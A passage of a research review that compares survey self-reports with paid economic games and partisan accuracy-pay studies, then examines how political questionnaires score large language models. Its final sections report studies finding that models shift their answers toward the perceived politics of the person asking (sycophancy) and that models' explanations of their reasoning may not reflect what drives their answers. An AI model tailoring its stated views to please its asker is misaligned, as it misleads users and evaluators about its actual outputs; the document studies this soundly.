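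Kerschbamer and Müller argue that immigration is partly an economic issue, because refugees are poor and a welfare state shares income with them. That explains why people who help those with less would favour it, but not why altruists were so much more favourable than the inequality-averse, who also help those with less. The two types differ in how they treat people who have more than they do, which has little to do with poverty. Education accounts for some of the gap, but most of it remained after the researchers adjusted for education, age, income and trust in government.

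The games may therefore measure how people treat strangers as well as what they think of inequality. This would help explain why the games predict views on refugees, which many people see as a cultural issue. Immigration is unusual among social issues because it is directly about helping outsiders, so the games may not predict views on abortion or religion.

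## How far paid choices can validate a survey question

Most experiments so far have found only weak links between people's politics and how they divide, send or contribute money. A strong link would make self-placement more credible, but researchers still couldn't safely substitute it for the paid choice. Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation*, make this argument about "experimentally validated" survey questions, which have become popular in economics. Researchers select these questions because they correlate with paid choices in one experiment, then use them in surveys where paying everyone would be too expensive.

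### A high correlation can still mislead

The argument involves three measurements of the same people:

- ***p*:** a paid choice, such as the amount someone gives away in a dictator game.
- ***q*:** a survey answer that is meant to stand in for *p*.
- ***y*:** an outcome that the researcher wants to relate to the preference, such as income or education.

The researcher wants to know how *p* relates to *y* but has only *q* and *y*. Chapman and colleagues split *q* into a part that reflects the paid choice and a confounding factor, which is variation in the survey answer that has nothing to do with it. Their example, with every variable rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, is:

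q = 0.9p + 0.436c

Here *c* is the confounding factor, which is uncorrelated with *p*. The survey answer correlates with the paid choice at 0.9, far higher than any correlation between a survey answer and a game in this literature. Now suppose that the paid choice correlates with the outcome at 0.224 and the confounding factor correlates with it at −0.975. The correlation between the survey answer and the outcome is then:

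0.9 × 0.224 + 0.436 × (−0.975) ≈ −0.22

A researcher who used the survey answer would find a relationship of the right size with the wrong sign. With only 300 participants, both correlations would be statistically significant about 97.5% of the time, so she could not tell from the results that the sign was wrong.

The example is extreme because the confounding factor and the outcome are almost identical. But when the survey answer correlates less with the paid choice, a much weaker confounding factor can have the same effect. The table below keeps the correlation between *p* and *y* at 0.224 and shows how strongly *c* would have to correlate with *y*, in the opposite direction, to cancel the true relationship, beyond which the sign reverses.

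| Correlation between survey answer and paid choice | Correlation between confounding factor and outcome that cancels the relationship |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.46 |
| 0.5 | −0.13 |
| 0.3 | −0.07 |
| 0.1 | −0.02 |

The last row applies to ideology, because the link between paid choices and self-placement in the German Internet Panel was about that weak.

### How much of the weakness is noise

Chapman and colleagues tested six preferences: risk tolerance, impatience, altruism, trust, reciprocity and willingness to punish unfair behaviour. Their data contain 13,157 observations from studies run between 2014 and 2021, including representative samples of Americans, older British people who had left school by 16, and students at three North American universities. Participants rated themselves from 0 to 10 on questions that the economist Armin Falk and colleagues had validated on students in Bonn,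 and made paid choices meant to measure the same preferences.

Among 4,950 American adults, the self-ratings correlated with the matching paid choices at between 0 and 0.16. Random noise could account for some of this weakness. People misread a row, or pick 6 on a day when they might as well have picked 7. Noise in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(signal in p × signal in q)

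"Signal" is the share of a measure's variation that isn't noise. Researchers can estimate it by taking the same measurement twice and correlating the results. In one of the American samples, two dictator-game choices correlated at 0.56 and two self-ratings of altruism at 0.73. If altruism as people rate it and altruism as they practise it really correlated at 0.5, a researcher with one of each would therefore observe:

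0.5 × √(0.56 × 0.73) ≈ 0.32

Repeated measures also let researchers correct correlations for noise. The noise in one answer is unrelated to the noise in its duplicate, so whatever the two answers share must be signal. The simplest correction is to divide the observed correlation by the square root in the formula. Chapman and colleagues use a more efficient version called ORIV, which combines all the pairings of the duplicates. A researcher can also average two choices, which would raise the share of signal in the dictator game from 56% to about 72%.

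| Preference | Bonn students | US adults | US adults, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Impatience | 0.08 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Altruism | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Trust | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Reciprocity | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Punishment | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The last column covers only the 1,950 adults who answered everything twice. Noise explains a good part of why the correlations are weak for altruism and reciprocity, very little for risk, and none for impatience. Chapman and colleagues subtract the correlation from 1 to estimate that 65% to 100% of each self-rating is unrelated to the matching paid choice. Squaring the correlation first, the more common way to measure shared variation, would put the unrelated part at about 90% or more.

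The correction removes only noise that differs between the two measurements, so if someone always picks 5 when a question is hard, that habit counts as signal. Chapman and colleagues found that people who did badly on a reasoning test were especially likely to choose 0, 5 or 10. People also answered the same self-rating question twice, about 20 minutes apart, and some probably remembered their first answer.

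Noise is unlikely to explain why self-placement predicts so little. In the German survey where people answered the left-right question twice in quick succession, the answers correlated at 0.86. If the paid choices in the German Internet Panel were as noisy as the American dictator game, correcting for noise in both measures would raise the correlation from about 0.1 to about 0.14, and the variation explained from 0.9% to about 2%. The correction could matter more for Groningen, where the main result uses a single choice per person. Nobody there made the same choice twice, so the noise in that choice can't be estimated.

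### What self-ratings pick up instead

For four of the six preferences, the self-rating correlated more strongly with another game than with the one it was designed to match, which should not happen if the self-rating were simply a noisy version of the paid choice. For example, people who rated themselves as willing to take risks gave more in the dictator game (a correlation of 0.19, corrected for noise) and sent more in the trust game (0.15). Both correlations were stronger than the one between the risk self-rating and choices between lotteries and safe payments (0.13).

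Chapman and colleagues also compared the self-ratings with sex, age, education and other characteristics. Men rated themselves 0.34 standard deviations more willing to take risks than women did. The gap was 0.35 after adjusting for the paid risk choices and 0.33 after adjusting for all six paid measures. It should have disappeared after adjustment if the self-rating were the paid choice plus random noise. Similarly, women rated themselves about 0.2 standard deviations more altruistic than men did, whether or not the researchers adjusted for what people gave.

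This test depends partly on the earlier results, because when a self-rating and a paid choice barely correlate, adjusting for one can hardly change the results for the other. The test also doesn't show that the self-ratings are wrong. Men may be more willing to take risks on the road or in their careers without choosing riskier lotteries. The self-rating would then contain real information about risk-taking that the lotteries don't measure. Chapman and colleagues call this part of the self-rating confounding because they openly treat paid choices as the "gold standard".

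*Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe* (Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026), another large study, partly contradicts these results. It repeated the Bonn study with 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. The self-ratings again predicted paid choices rather weakly, but each correlated most strongly with the game it was meant to match. The students may have been more attentive than people answering online at home, because they came to a laboratory, where the researchers corrected and helped anyone who had misunderstood a game.

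### Whether the argument applies to left and right

None of the six preferences is political ideology, and Chapman and colleagues didn't test any left-right question. Their algebra holds for any three variables, but it poses a problem for ideology research only under certain conditions.

Some researchers use self-placement as a substitute for an economic preference, for example when they take a left-wing score to mean that someone thinks inequality is unfair. Others only want to know which political camp people belong to. If self-placement also reflects religion or national identity, that is part of what they are trying to measure, so it isn't a confounder for them.

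Self-placement can mislead when the part of it that is unrelated to the economic preference is related to the outcome. Suppose an economist uses self-placement to find out whether people who value equality are happier. If religious people tend to place themselves on the right and also tend to be happier, right-wingers will look happier even if views on equality make no difference. Education may be a real example, since better-educated people place themselves slightly further left but are more accepting of income differences. That evidence compares two survey questions, though, and views on equality measured through paid choices might relate to education differently.

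Finally, the paid choice has to measure the preference better than the label does. If people who want a more equal society see no connection between that goal and a few euros in a laboratory, the confounding factor is in the game rather than in the label.

The Groningen experiment could not have shown whether survey answers and paid choices relate to an outcome in the same way, because Laméris and colleagues tested only whether the answers predict the choices. A fuller test would measure all three in the same people. Kerschbamer and Müller's German data include self-placement, paid choices, education and income, so someone could probably run this test without a new experiment.

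### What payment changes

Paid choices differ from survey answers because they involve money and because people act in a specific situation instead of describing themselves in general. Hypothetical games help to separate these two differences, because they describe the same kind of situation without paying anyone.

Fallucchi, Marietta Leina and Quercia (2026), in *Validating a survey measure of conditional cooperation*, gave 259 students in Verona a hypothetical prisoner's dilemma and, at least a week later, a paid one. In the hypothetical version, two people each have €10 and can keep it or send it to the other, who receives two and a half times as much. Students said what they would do if the other person sent the money and if the other person kept it. The paid version had the same structure but was presented as a table of payoffs. Each player earned €15 if both cooperated and €6 if neither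 did. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got €19.

Most students were conditional cooperators, meaning that they cooperated if the other player did and defected otherwise.

| Answer in the hypothetical game | Students | Conditional cooperators in the paid game |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 214 | 82% |
| Anything else | 45 | 58% |

The survey also included 30 questions about cooperative skills, a personality test, and general questions about trust, altruism, reciprocity, patience and other traits. When the researchers entered 19 measures from the survey into one model, the hypothetical game was the best predictor of conditional cooperation. Patience was the only other consistent predictor, and unexpectedly, more patient students cooperated less.

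Fallucchi and colleagues' conclusion that well-designed hypothetical games can reliably substitute for paid ones is too optimistic when the aim is to predict what individuals will do. The correlation between the two versions was 0.224, and all 19 measures together explained only about 2% of the variation in paid behaviour after adjustment for the number of predictors. About 72% of students were the same type in both games, but roughly 66% would have matched by chance because conditional cooperators were common. The hypothetical game was particularly bad at identifying free riders, who defect whatever the other player does. Only 8 of the 20 people who said they would free-ride did so in the paid game.

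The share of free riders rose from 8% in the hypothetical game to 19% in the paid one, and most of the additional free riders had said they would cooperate conditionally. Payment is the most obvious of several possible explanations, since cooperating now cost money. The amounts, the description and the setting also changed, and the hypothetical game always came first. Randomly assigning people to a paid or an unpaid version of the same game would be a cleaner test of payment.

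Kosfeld and colleagues found a similar advantage for hypothetical games in all five countries. They searched for the pair of survey questions that best predicted each paid choice. Nearly all the best pairs included a hypothetical version of a game, and once a pair included one, the choice of self-rating to go with it made little difference. When the researchers grouped measures that tended to vary together, the hypothetical games were grouped with the paid games, while the self-ratings formed separate groups.

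These results suggest that much of the gap between surveys and experiments comes from the kind of question, not the lack of money. But hypothetical and paid choices may also agree for reasons unrelated to trust, since someone who misunderstands the trust game may misunderstand it the same way both times. This is why Campbell and Fiske put more weight on agreement between dissimilar methods. Many "paid" experiments, including the one in the German Internet Panel, are also close to hypothetical in practice because each choice costs so little on average.

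### Paying partisans for correct answers

Political scientists have paid survey respondents to find out whether they mean what they say about politics. Democrats and Republicans often disagree about facts, such as whether unemployment has gone up under a particular president. They may believe different things, or they may give the answer that flatters their party because it feels good and has no penalty. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) develops a theory of such expressive answers and tests it by offering some respondents money for correct ones. If the gap between the parties shrinks when respondents are paid for accuracy, some of the original disagreement probably didn't reflect what they believed.

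In a recent example, *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) asked Americans to forecast inflation over the next year. They surveyed about 1,000 people in September 2024, before the presidential election, and about 1,000 in March 2025, after the Republicans had taken over the presidency. About half of the second group had also taken part in the first survey. Some participants were due a fixed $4 a year later, while others could earn up to $10 depending on how accurate their forecast was.

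| Average forecast without accuracy pay | September 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 1.72% | 11.62% |
| Republicans | 6.02% | −2.12% |

Paying people for accuracy reduced the gap between the parties' forecasts by about 70%. Rholes and Wabitsch conclude that most of the disagreement is cheap talk. In an earlier study they cite, by Peterson and Iyengar, payment reduced partisan divides on topics such as climate change, gun sales and unemployment by about a third.

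Cheap talk is one explanation for these reductions, but payment can also change sincere answers. Someone who forecasts 12% inflation for free may believe it in the moment because she is thinking about how much she dislikes the president. With money at stake, she may think harder and remember that prices haven't risen that fast in recent years, or she may look up a professional forecast.

There is also evidence that many partisan answers are sincere. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports on a study that found that partisan differences in perceptions of the economy after the 2024 election may reflect real beliefs. *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022), a review of this research, concludes that the evidence for insincere answers is limited and warns that making partisan answers costly may hide the loyalties that guide people's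 political behaviour. Nobody pays voters to be accurate, so an unpaid forecast may be a better guide to someone's vote than a paid one.

These studies don't show how much people shape their left-right answers to make an impression. A researcher can pay someone for a correct answer about inflation but not for truthfully placing herself at 3 on a ten-point left-right scale, because there is nothing to check the 3 against.

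### Do games deserve to be the standard?

The case for judging surveys by games is that choices in games have consequences and economists can connect them to theory. For example, they can use a choice between a lottery and a safe payment to calculate how much someone dislikes risk. But researchers care about games because they are supposed to predict behaviour outside the laboratory. If they don't, a survey question's failure to predict choices in a game may not matter.

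In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) had the same people play several games, then compared their choices with how they behaved in real situations and how they said they had behaved in the past. The journal version, which also reviews earlier studies, concludes that the games "do a poor job" of explaining either kind of behaviour.

Noise could again explain some of this. Whether someone helps a stranger on a particular day depends on her mood, her schedule and who is asking. If only 30% of the variation in such an act were signal, and the game were as noisy as the American dictator game, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.2. Chapman and colleagues think better corrections for noise have weakened the complaint that games predict little, and they report meaningful correlations between paid choices and people's characteristics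 and self-reported behaviour. But a critic who excuses games for failing to predict a single noisy act should also excuse survey questions such as self-placement for failing to predict a single choice in Groningen.

Kosfeld and colleagues found that survey measures predicted differences between individuals better than games did, such as their sex, whether they smoked and whether they had financial investments, while games better predicted differences between countries, such as levels of corruption and human development. The comparison between individuals favours surveys somewhat, because people also reported their smoking and investments in a survey. The comparison between countries includes only a handful of countries. Kosfeld and colleagues say their data can't settle which type of measure is better.

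It is also hard to distinguish between preferences using games. In Chapman and colleagues' American sample, the amounts people gave in the dictator game and sent in the trust game correlated at 1.02 after correction for noise. The correction can push an estimate above 1, the maximum for an ordinary correlation. The two games were measuring practically the same thing, though economists use one for altruism and the other for trust. If two survey questions overlapped this much, economists would probably doubt that they were separate measures.

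A game is a reasonable standard for testing claims about how people trade off their own and others' payoffs, but a much weaker one for political ideology. A vote, a campaign donation or a signature on a petition is closer to what most researchers want to explain when they ask about left and right. In Zurich, self-placement closely matched how people had voted but not how they divided money. This suggests that the question measures people's political side well but their taste for equal payments badly.

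### When survey answers predict choices

Survey answers predict choices better when people understand the question and answer carefully. In the American samples, self-rated altruism correlated with dictator-game giving at 0.16 overall, but at 0.38 among the 235 people with the highest scores on part of the reasoning test. A question validated on students may therefore predict choices less well in the general population. For example, the link between right-wing self-placement and efficiency in Groningen, if it is real, may be weaker in the general population.

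Comparing groups also requires that people in each group use the scale in the same way. Chapman and colleagues compared their older, less educated British participants with similar Americans. The self-ratings and the paid choices both showed a significant difference in the same direction for only one of the six preferences, trust. A question can therefore predict choices reasonably well within each country and still be wrong about which country's people are more patient or generous.

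A close match between the survey question and the paid choice seems to matter most. The self-rating of impatience had no relationship with the paid measure. The self-rating is about whether people tend to postpone things they should do right away, while the paid task measures how much money they would accept today instead of a later payment. Someone can put off her tax return every year and still be happy to wait for a larger sum. The self-rating of altruism mentions giving to charity as an example, and in Bonn, where the money in the dictator game went to a charity, the correlation was 0.39. In the American samples, the money went to another participant and the correlation was much lower, though noise may account for much of that difference.

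A narrower survey question doesn't necessarily match the paid choice more closely. The Swedish question about government responsibility predicted giving less well than left-right self-placement did, perhaps because someone can want a small state and still be generous to a stranger. Support for the Swiss proposals on redistribution predicted donations comparatively well, and there the match was much closer because the donations went to campaigns on the same subject.

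The simplest way to improve the match in Groningen would be to show people the three-person table and ask which division they would choose if it were real. Their answers would almost certainly predict the paid choice better than their left-right self-placement from 1 to 10 does. But researchers would learn less about politics, because the question would describe the same choice as the game. The alternative is to keep the left-right question and change the paid choice, for instance by letting people divide real money between left-wing and right-wing organisations. Self-placement would probably predict that choice well, although the result would show only that people support the side they say they are on, not whether they want incomes to be more or less equal.

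## What political questionnaires measure in language models

Researchers also give political questionnaires to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and interpret the scores as the models' ideology. Unlike a person, a model can answer the same question hundreds of times under slightly different conditions, so researchers can fairly easily see how much a score depends on the wording, the language and who seems to be asking.

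### How a model gets a score

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements. Respondents strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each one, with no neutral option. The website turns the answers into two scores from −10 to 10. One runs from the economic left to the economic right, and the other from libertarian to authoritarian views on social questions. Researchers typically send a model one statement at a time and tell it to reply with only one of the four options.

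The site doesn't publish its scoring formula, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 random sets of answers. They found that 18 statements count towards the economic score, 43 count towards the social score and one counts towards neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by about 1.1 points on average and the social score by about 0.5.

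Response habits unrelated to politics can affect these scores. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that always chose "strongly disagree" would score 4.4 points towards the authoritarian end. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, classified 36 statements as right-wing and 20 as left-wing by hand, and concluded that a habit of agreeing would push the score to the right. Both papers imply that such habits distort scores on social questions, but they differ on the direction.

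Random answers tend to average out near zero, so a score near the centre can come from moderate answers or from a model that barely responds to the statements. *Large Means Left* (2025) found that larger models scored further left than smaller ones, but some of the small models may only look moderate because their answers are inconsistent.

Opinion polls avoid the problem of deciding which answers are left-wing, because researchers can compare a model with real voters. Törnberg and Schimmel used 1,540 questions from the American Trends Panel, a survey by the Pew Research Center. Suppose a question has four options in order, and the two parties' supporters answer like this:

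| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Republicans | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

If a model picks option 2, its distance from the Democrats is the average number of steps between option 2 and the options they picked:

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.75

The same calculation gives a distance of 1.2 from the Republicans, so the answer counts as closer to the Democrats. Statisticians call this measure the Wasserstein distance. Törnberg and Schimmel divide it by its largest possible value to make questions with different numbers of options comparable.

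Most models score left of centre on both kinds of test. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to 26 models ten times each. All 26 had average scores on the economic left, and 25 were also on the libertarian side.

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) was an early warning about such scores. Most of the studies it reviewed had forced models to choose one of the Political Compass Test's options. Models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose. Their answers also depended on how researchers forced the choice and paraphrased the statements, and changed again when models could respond in their own words.

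### Changing who asks

Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether the scores also depend on who is asking. In April 2026, they gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the full set of poll questions, the Political Compass Test and a shorter Pew quiz. They then repeated both quizzes and the 500 poll questions that divided the parties most, adding a sentence about the asker but keeping the questions and answer options the same. One version was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The experiment produced 30,990 responses.

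| Asker | Answers closer to Democrats (range across the six models) |
|---|---|
| No information | 70–77% |
| Academic researcher | Within 5 points of the above |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative asker cut the share of answers closer to Democrats by 28 to 62 percentage points, so all six models went from answering more like Democrats to answering more like Republicans. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six moved from the left to the right of the midpoint, while GPT-4o stayed on the left. The academic asker made little difference, so the effect doesn't come from simply adding an introduction. It also can't be due to chance variation between runs, because repeating the main conditions three more times gave nearly the same results.

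Törnberg and Schimmel attribute the shift to accommodation (AI researchers also call it sycophancy), in which a model's answers move towards what the prompt suggests the asker wants. Human respondents can similarly adjust their answers to suit an interviewer. If models accommodate, the usual anonymous prompt isn't necessarily neutral, because it may still contain cues about the asker that affect the answers.

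The researchers asked the models to describe the person asking. In 94% of 353 replies, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. In another test with 30 questions, the models first had to name the answer the asker wanted to hear, then give their own. With no information about the asker, they named the answer typical of Democrats 75% of the time. The figure was 87% for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one.

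The 75% figure is suggestive but hard to interpret. A model that knows nothing about the asker may name the answer it would give anyway, in which case its own lean explains the expectation rather than resulting from it. Törnberg and Schimmel caution that models' accounts of their reasoning may not match what produces their answers.

Other experiments confirm that models respond to an asker's politics. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models short biographies of users, followed by questions from national election surveys. Models moved left for users described as liberal and right for those described as conservative. The user's stated ideology mattered much more than race, sex, age or education. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separated the effect of a user's identity from that of the user's stated opinion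 on the issue. In tests that also gave the models a political role, identity explained at least as much of the variation in answers as opinion did for each of the five models.

### Accommodation, a ceiling or a real lean

Törnberg and Schimmel report that models' answers moved eight times as far towards a conservative asker as towards a progressive one. This may be a ceiling effect, since models that already give mostly left-wing answers have little room to move further left.

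The ratio of eight also depends on how the researchers measured movement. In the made-up poll question above, if a model switches from option 2 to option 1 to please a progressive, its distance from the Democrats stays at 0.75, so this counts as no accommodation. If it switches from option 2 to option 3 to please a conservative, its distance from the Republicans falls from 1.2 to 0.8.

The asymmetry is much smaller in the share of answers closer to Democrats. Judging by the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the progressive asker raised this share by about 15 of a possible 26 points, and the conservative asker lowered it by about 45 of a possible 74. Each shift was therefore roughly 60% of the maximum possible. This rough calculation suggests that a ceiling could account for most of the difference.

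Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, reach a similar conclusion about models that play political roles. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models respond more strongly to right-wing authoritarian roles than to left-wing libertarian ones. Bućan and colleagues point out that models start from the left, so they have to move further to reach the right. On a scale from 0 (far right) to 100 (far left), a model that starts at 70 might move to 95 when it plays a leftist and to 10 when it plays a rightist. It moves more than twice as far when it plays a rightist, but ends up 10 points from the right-wing extreme, compared with 5 points from the left-wing extreme when it plays a leftist.

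Across the six models, the further left a model started, the further right it moved for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. This is Törnberg and Schimmel's main evidence for accommodation. They argue that if the scores reflected firm convictions, the most left-wing models should have moved the least.

This is weak evidence for three reasons. With only six models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.03 to 0.98. Each model's shift is calculated from its starting score, so if all the models ended up in roughly the same place, those that started further left would necessarily have moved further. As Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge, limits at the ends of the scale would produce the same pattern. The case for accommodation rests much more on the size of the shift.

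Even this has another possible explanation. Some models may have treated "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to play a conservative, because many prompts that begin that way are. Törnberg and Schimmel think instruction-following almost certainly contributed, but they don't think it explains everything.

This does not show that the left-wing lean itself is an artefact. If models mainly leaned left to please an imagined academic, they should have moved noticeably to the right for other askers. On the 30 most divisive questions, presenting the asker as a student made no difference. Presenting the asker as a retiree or an "ordinary American" moved answers away from the Democrats by about 3% of the maximum distance, compared with 47% for the conservative Republican.

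The lean also appears in written answers. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined which argument models presented first. On average, the first argument was libertarian 62.5% of the time on social questions and left-wing 57.3% of the time on economic questions. Models don't necessarily endorse the argument they open with, but they were also more likely to dismiss it when it was authoritarian or right-wing.

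The best explanation is therefore that models lean left when they know nothing about the asker's politics, but the asker's stated political identity can easily outweigh that lean. It remains unclear how much of the lean is itself accommodation to the asker, since nobody has found a prompt that is certain to be neutral.

### Wording and unrelated training

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) examined which technical choices affect the scores of four small models. Settings that control how randomly a model picks its words made little difference. The wording of the instructions significantly affected the economic score, but its effect on the social score was less consistent.

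They also tested fine-tuning, which is extra training of a finished model on a smaller collection of text. They fine-tuned each model on eight collections, four political and four neutral, and ran 2,693 tests. If the test measured something like political views, political text should have changed the scores more than neutral text. But neutral text significantly changed a score in 26 of 32 comparisons, and political text in 24 of 32.

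These counts don't measure how large the changes were or whether they went in the same direction, so political text could still have had a distinctive effect. But the finding means that a model's political score can change after training unrelated to politics.

Rephrasing a political question can change people's answers as well as language models'. Removing the words "liberal" and "conservative" from the American self-placement question more than halved its correlation with party. Kamal and colleagues therefore overstate people's consistency when they say that people, unlike models, don't change their answers when someone rephrases a question. A stronger contrast would need people and models to answer the same rephrased questions.

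The political connotations of a term can change a model's answer. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked models the same question using the terms that each side prefers, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The seven models with publicly available weights switched sides on the issue in 16.9% of these pairs, and the three closed models did so in 4.2%. A model may be adjusting its answer to suit the kind of person who uses the term, or responding to what the term implies about migrants. Either way, researchers can unintentionally influence the score through the terms they choose.

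### Language and translation

Changing the language of a questionnaire changes every word in it. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass Test, four times each. These are the average economic scores, where lower numbers are further left:

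| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

All five models stayed on the economic left in every language, but their left-to-right order changed. Of the ten possible pairs of models, four or five were in the opposite order in Spanish or French from their order in English. Two unrelated rankings would disagree about five pairs on average, so the English ranking was almost useless for predicting the others.

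The reversals are less dramatic than they sound. In English, the three OpenAI models are less than 0.07 points apart, too close for their order to be meaningful. All four economic reversals in Spanish come from Mistral Large, which went from the least left-wing model to the most.

Either the models or the translations could be responsible. A Spanish statement may be slightly stronger than the English one, or use a word with different associations, so a model that responded to meaning the same way in both languages would still get different scores. Even if the translation is perfect, the model may answer differently because it learned from different texts in Spanish and English. It may also infer a different kind of asker from the language, which would be another case of accommodation.

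Levy Yeyati and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by using the translation program DeepL to retranslate the English original into Spanish and French. Of the 13 language differences that had been robust to the choice of questions, 12 remained. The official translations are therefore not the main cause. But both the official and new translations have to use Spanish words for English political concepts, and they may change the meaning in the same way.

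Rephrasing the statements within each language had larger effects. GPT-3.5's move to the right in Spanish disappeared. In English, rephrasing moved four models between 0.9 and 2.5 points to the right on the economic axis, as much as many of the changes between languages. The researchers collected these answers separately, so wording may not explain all of the movement. A different political quiz also showed language differences, but often in different models or directions. It would help to know how bilingual people answer the two versions, because a gap in their answers too would suggest that the translation contributes to the difference.

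Evidence from other studies is mixed on how much language affects a model's political position. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a study by Weeber and others that used statements from voting advice websites and found hardly any differences between five Western European languages. But Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, found that the language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the variation in political position as the choice of model did. They analysed about 74,000 passages that 11 models wrote in 16 languages, so the effect isn't confined to multiple-choice tests.

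### Whether differences between models are stable

A defender of these tests could reply that comparisons between models matter more than absolute scores. If each prompt shifts all models' scores by the same amount, a questionnaire could still show which models are further left.

Sakhawat and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They gave seven models three political quizzes, with ten different introductions to each statement. On the five axes they highlight, the choice of model explained 90% to 98% of the variation in scores, and the introduction explained less than 2%. Grok 4.1 Fast scored far to the economic right of the other models, which could have inflated the result. But a calculation from the published averages suggests that without Grok, the choice of model would still explain about 97% of the variation in Political Compass economic scores.

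The introductions differed only slightly, with wordings such as "What is your view on" or "How do you feel about the following proposition". The statements, the answer options and the rest of the instructions stayed the same. Even so, the choice of model explained only 73% of the variation on one axis, which measures attitudes to authority. The result shows that scores are robust to trivial rewording, but it doesn't settle whether they are robust to other changes.

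Bućan and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They had seven models respond to 70 statements, both without a role and while playing 12 political roles, from moderate to extreme. The role explained 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% on the axis from progress to tradition, and the choice of model explained less than 3% of either.

Both results can be true because the share of variation explained by the choice of model depends on what else researchers vary. Suppose one model averages −3 and another −1. If rewording moves each of them up or down by 0.2, the choice of model explains 96% of the variation. If political roles move them up or down by 6 instead, the choice of model explains only 3%, although the two averages are still the same distance apart. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that their roles had a large effect partly because they chose them to cover the whole political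 range.

A small share for the model therefore doesn't mean that the comparison between models fails. The question is whether the models keep their order, and they don't always. These are Political Compass scores for four of Törnberg and Schimmel's models, on a scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right):

| Model | No information about asker | Conservative Republican asker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.31 | +0.50 |
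| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.26 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| GPT-5 | −1.07 | +0.47 |

When the asker was conservative, DeepSeek-R1 moved from second furthest left to furthest right, and GPT-4o was the only model still on the left. The original gaps were small, so much of the original order may have been chance, but the new gap between GPT-4o and the other models is not small. Together with the language results, these shifts mean a ranking holds only under conditions similar to those of the test.

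In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues also argue that scores from direct political questions are too unstable to compare models reliably. They found that scores became more stable when the prompt included examples of answers from human surveys.

### Repeatable scores and valid scores

A model that gives the same answers every time has a repeatable score, but that score may not measure ideology. Whether the score is valid depends on what researchers take it to mean.

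In Sakhawat and colleagues' data, the economic scores from the three quizzes correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. This agreement between tests is decent evidence of convergent validity, though not the strongest kind, since all three quizzes ask models to agree or disagree with similar statements.

The social scores did much worse. The Political Compass calls one end of its social axis "authoritarian", but scores on this axis correlated at only 0.03 with another quiz's measure of attitudes to authority, and at 0.72 with that quiz's measure of cultural progressivism. A model could therefore get a very stable "libertarian" score because its answers on culture are progressive, whatever its answers about state power.

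Debevc and colleagues found that scores shifted systematically when models first wrote a free answer and then chose the option that matched it. Writing a free answer is closer to how people use chatbots, so the score from a bare multiple-choice test may be a poor guide to what users read.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests treating scores as the positions a model expresses in a particular role and context, without assuming an underlying commitment. Read this way, a questionnaire can support a claim such as that a model answers anonymous English poll questions more like a Democrat than a Republican. Calling the model left-wing is a stronger claim, because it implies that the lean would carry over to other users, languages and tasks.

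Bućan and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they say that a model's default position "barely matters in deployment" because instructions can move it so easily. Many people who ask a chatbot about taxes or immigration never mention their politics, and the small shifts for the student, the retiree and the "ordinary American" suggest that they would get something close to the default answer. The default score is much less informative about the answers given to users who do reveal their politics.

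## Whether language models' answers predict their choices

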